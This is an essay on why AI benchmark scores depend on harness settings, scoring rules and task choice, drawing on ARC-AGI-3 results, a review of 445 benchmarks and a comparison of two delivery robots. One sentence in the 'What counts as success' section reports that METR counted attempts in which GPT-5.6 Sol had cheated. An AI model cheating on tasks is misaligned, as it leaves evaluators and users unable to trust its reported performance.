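ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and uses "compaction", which summarises a long history to shorten it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

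| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. With no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one. Changing the reasoning effort moved its score by about 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter harness. So we can't say how robust Astra's performance is even to a change in reasoning effort without specifying the harness.

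OpenAI had found the same kind of effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as much output.

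OpenAI concludes that people comparing models should use these settings, which match the way its products work. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since the settings belong to its own programming interface, but the argument has merit. If someone erased robot B's map after every corridor, B would explore the new building badly, and the result would be a poor guide to how well B explores when it keeps its map. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and because a truly general system should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different systems, since only OpenAI's settings include the developer's memory features.

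Other harnesses give further results. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a verified score of 30.16% for that Anthropic model, tested in July 2026. NVIDIA claims that its agent system, AVO, reaches 100% with the same model, and credits the whole system's design rather than the model alone. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor had also scored 100%. Comparing any of these figures with Astra's 62.7% would require knowing that the games and the harness were the same.

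When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement on 7.8%, but it is about 37 points below the maximum.

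### What counts as success

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon vary more than twentyfold with the scoring rule. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR put Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

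Most scores involve a similar choice without such a public list of alternatives. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial analysis correctly on all five attempts. The average over attempts could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, because each of the other questions could have had up to four correct answers out of five. A company that will use the first answer it gets wants the average, while one that needs the same result every month may prefer the stricter figure.

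A score also depends on which tasks are counted. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Even with full marks on those nine, Fable would have closed the gap only if it had averaged less than about 25% on the other tasks. The lead is therefore probably real, but its size depends on an exclusion that a reader of the headline wouldn't know about.

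Even "human level" on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the criterion. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, whereas OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Both claims can be true, because the first concerns whether people can finish the games and the second concerns how efficiently a typical tester played them. An agent that scored 60% would be below human level if the standard were 100%, but above it if the standard were the average tester's score.

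### A review of 445 benchmarks

Whether a benchmark score can support claims about these properties is a question of construct validity. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as intelligence or flexibility, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about it. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed to check personality tests but couldn't compare the results with personality itself.

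Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmarks for language models meet this standard. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 benchmarks and answered questions about what each was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed.

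About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of cases, the property being measured was a composite of several abilities. "Agentic capabilities", for example, might include recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right format. When an agent fails, a single score for a composite can't show which ability was missing.

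The tasks often differed from the uses that made the construct interesting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while about 41% used at least some artificial tasks. 17% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. Random sampling gives a clearer reason to expect similar results on the items left out, though the other benchmarks may still have chosen their items well. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most papers a reader couldn't tell a small improvement from chance. Slightly more than half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

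Two reviewers judged each of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages are rough estimates. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review and anything published after 2024, so its findings do not cover ARC-AGI-3.

Bean and colleagues call GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics problems, and object only when people treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Similarly, the magazine's test of delivery robots is a valid measure of deliveries in a tidy office, but it becomes misleading when the magazine uses it to name the most robust robot of the year.

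### What benchmarks are good for

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that the alternatives are often worse. Chollet grants that benchmarks have driven much of the progress in AI, because everyone faces the same test, the test is cheap to repeat, and other people can reproduce the results. Scoring by human judges is expensive and subjective. If the magazine replaced its test with an editor's impression of each robot, readers would know less about the robots.

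A defender can also argue, correctly, that a definition must be testable. We can define a robust robot as one that keeps its function under a stated range of disturbances, but the claim that B is robust to blocked corridors means little until somebody blocks one. This doesn't make any particular test the definition. Somebody could block a corridor with trolleys or with cardboard boxes, and if the results differed, the company would want to know why. It would not conclude that there were two kinds of robustness unless the difference mattered for its deliveries.

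A third defence of benchmark scores is that they correlate with each other. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, enough for the research organisation Epoch AI to combine many scores into a single Capabilities Index. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people's results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests, and proposed a single factor of general intelligence to explain it. If scores on very different tests rise together, each may reflect something broader than its own tasks, which would weaken the objection that a benchmark samples only one context.

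In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both sides of this argument. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities and 39 meant to measure safety. They gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels were accurate, the rankings from two reasoning benchmarks should be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a knowledge benchmark. But rankings from capability benchmarks with different labels were often as similar as rankings from benchmarks with the same label.

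This supports combining capability scores into an index, because the scores seem to have a good deal in common. It also suggests that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple-choice questions, sometimes produced more similar results than benchmarks that were labelled as testing the same property. In one case, model rankings on a test of social bias resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Likewise, a test called a flexibility benchmark might not measure flexibility separately from general competence.

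Safety benchmarks with the same label, by contrast, often produced rankings that agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues note that a weak correlation can mean either that one of the tests is invalid or that both are valid tests of different things with the same name. The second case is probably common for robustness, since a robot that copes with wet floors may fail in a blocked corridor.

The correlation defence is also limited because the study used only single-turn tasks, in which a model answers a single question. It doesn't show that an agent's recovery from faults, adaptation to new tasks or need for help would vary with the same general factor. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which is some reason to doubt that these properties would.

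The other limit is that a correlation across many systems can fail for the one a buyer is considering. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but measuring a child's height does not show how many words that child knows. An index built from a hundred delivery robots might work well if most of the good ones were good at everything. It would still mislead a company that bought robot A because of its score on ordinary days and then moved to another building.

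An index is therefore useful for tracking the general progress of AI models over time. However, claims of robustness, flexibility and autonomy are mostly about what a given agent will do when a particular thing changes, which an index does not show.

### From scores to a profile

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has proposed a different approach called ability-oriented evaluation. In a 2017 survey of AI evaluation, as Chollet relates, he observed that the field had been very successful at building systems that perform tasks without having the intelligence people need for them. Whereas a skill is performance on a particular task, an ability is a more abstract quality that accounts for performance on many tasks, including tasks new to the system. Evaluators can only infer an ability from varied results. Hernández-Orallo and co-workers also proposed "universal psychometrics", which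 would extend this kind of testing from people to animals and machines. In 2017 he described ability-oriented approaches as "still very incipient".

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For an AI agent, the operating conditions include its intended users, its tools and the inputs it is likely to receive. On their account, average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability but doesn't support a claim of reliability. They also hold that if somebody changes the model, its instructions or one of its tools, the affected parts need new tests, because the old results came from a different system.

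A benchmark that compares only final answers would give credit for a right conclusion reached through invalid reasoning, even though the reasoning has failed. If a system notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the matter to a person, it has behaved reliably, but the same benchmark would mark the missing answer as a failure.

The evaluators would then vary the context along named dimensions, preferably one at a time before combining them. For the robots, these might be the state of the floor, the number of blocked corridors and the age of the map. If B's success fell steadily with each extra obstacle but hardly changed with the floor, the company would learn something about the limits of B's route planning that an average would not show. Similarly, Bean and colleagues recommend labelling each GSM8K problem with the amount of reading comprehension and logical reasoning it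 requires. A model's errors would then show which of the two it lacked.

Some task types should stay unknown to the developers until the test. Chollet mentions two competitions, the Animal-AI Olympics and GVGAI, that evaluated agents on tasks or games they hadn't seen. Evaluators have to keep inventing tasks, because a task is no longer new to developers once they have studied it. The evaluators' idea of a new task may also be narrower than what the agent will meet in use.

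The results should also include outside help, such as calls to a person during the test, hours that engineers spent preparing the system, and the features of the harness. If this help is left out, A's mapped buildings look like A's own achievement. A record of which kinds of help the agent had permission to do without is also useful.

Finally, the evaluators would report the results separately instead of combining them into one number. A measure from robot navigation illustrates what combining them can hide. As Lassiter and Bent set it out, the measure weights each success by how direct the route was:

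SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trips. For trip i, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot reached its destination and 0 if not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, the same as a robot that always takes the shortest route but arrives on only half its trips. A company delivering parcels would much prefer the first robot, and reporting success and distance separately would make the choice obvious.

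A profile is longer than a score, it doesn't produce a ranking, and someone still has to choose its dimensions. It also can't include disturbances that nobody has thought of. But it shows which dimensions were chosen, so a reader with a different use in mind can see which results apply and which are missing.

### Choosing between the two robots

For robots A and B, a profile would contain the following. Losses are percentage-point drops from the success rate on an ordinary day. The range for deliveries without help assumes at most one call per delivery.

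| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | the robot and its own software | the robot and its own software |
| Success on an ordinary day | 95% | 80% |
| Loss on a wet floor | 5 | 2 |
| Loss in a blocked corridor | 55 | 5 |
| Loss in a new building, on arrival | 85 | 20 |
| Cost of reaching 78% in the new building | 20 hours of engineers' work | 2 hours of its own exploration |
| Calls for a person, per 100 ordinary deliveries | 1 | 12 |
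| Success without help on an ordinary day | 94–95% | 68–80% |
| Calls for a person in the other conditions | not counted | not counted |
| New types of task, such as collecting parcels | not tested | not tested |
| Who decides what to deliver and where | the company | the company |

Suppose first that a company stays in one building and keeps its corridors clear. A is the better choice, because it delivers more parcels on dry and wet floors and rarely needs staff. A's poor results in the new building do not matter to this company, which would never use B's flexibility.

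If corridors are sometimes blocked, whether A or B delivers more parcels depends on how often. Let b be the share of deliveries that meet a blocked corridor, and suppose that the rest take place in ordinary conditions. Out of every 100 parcels, A delivers 95 − 55b and B delivers 80 − 5b. These are equal when b is 0.3, so A delivers more in total only if fewer than 30% of deliveries meet a blocked corridor.

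An exhibition company that works in a different building every week should choose B. Suppose each robot attempts ten deliveries an hour in a 40-hour week, but delivers nothing until its map is finished. Engineers spend 20 hours mapping the building for A, which then delivers 190 parcels in the rest of the week. B explores for two hours and then delivers about 296. A would catch up only after about 103 working hours, or nearly 13 eight-hour days.

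This result depends on when the company learns its next address. If engineers can map the building beforehand, A starts at 95% on the first morning and delivers more than B from then on. The company would pay for the engineers' 20 hours, but neither robot's flexibility would change. A company that learns the address a month before moving its headquarters could reasonably buy A, but one that learns it on the day could not.

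For a night shift with nobody in the building, the delivery rates without human help matter most. In clear corridors, A is the safer choice because it would deliver at least 94% of its parcels alone, while B would deliver at most 80%.

If cleaners leave trolleys in the corridors at night, the profile is not enough to choose between the robots. B scored 75% in a blocked corridor and A scored 40%, but nobody counted the calls for help in that condition. Many of B's deliveries may have succeeded only because staff helped, and no staff would be there at night. The company would have to test both robots again in a blocked corridor with no staff present.
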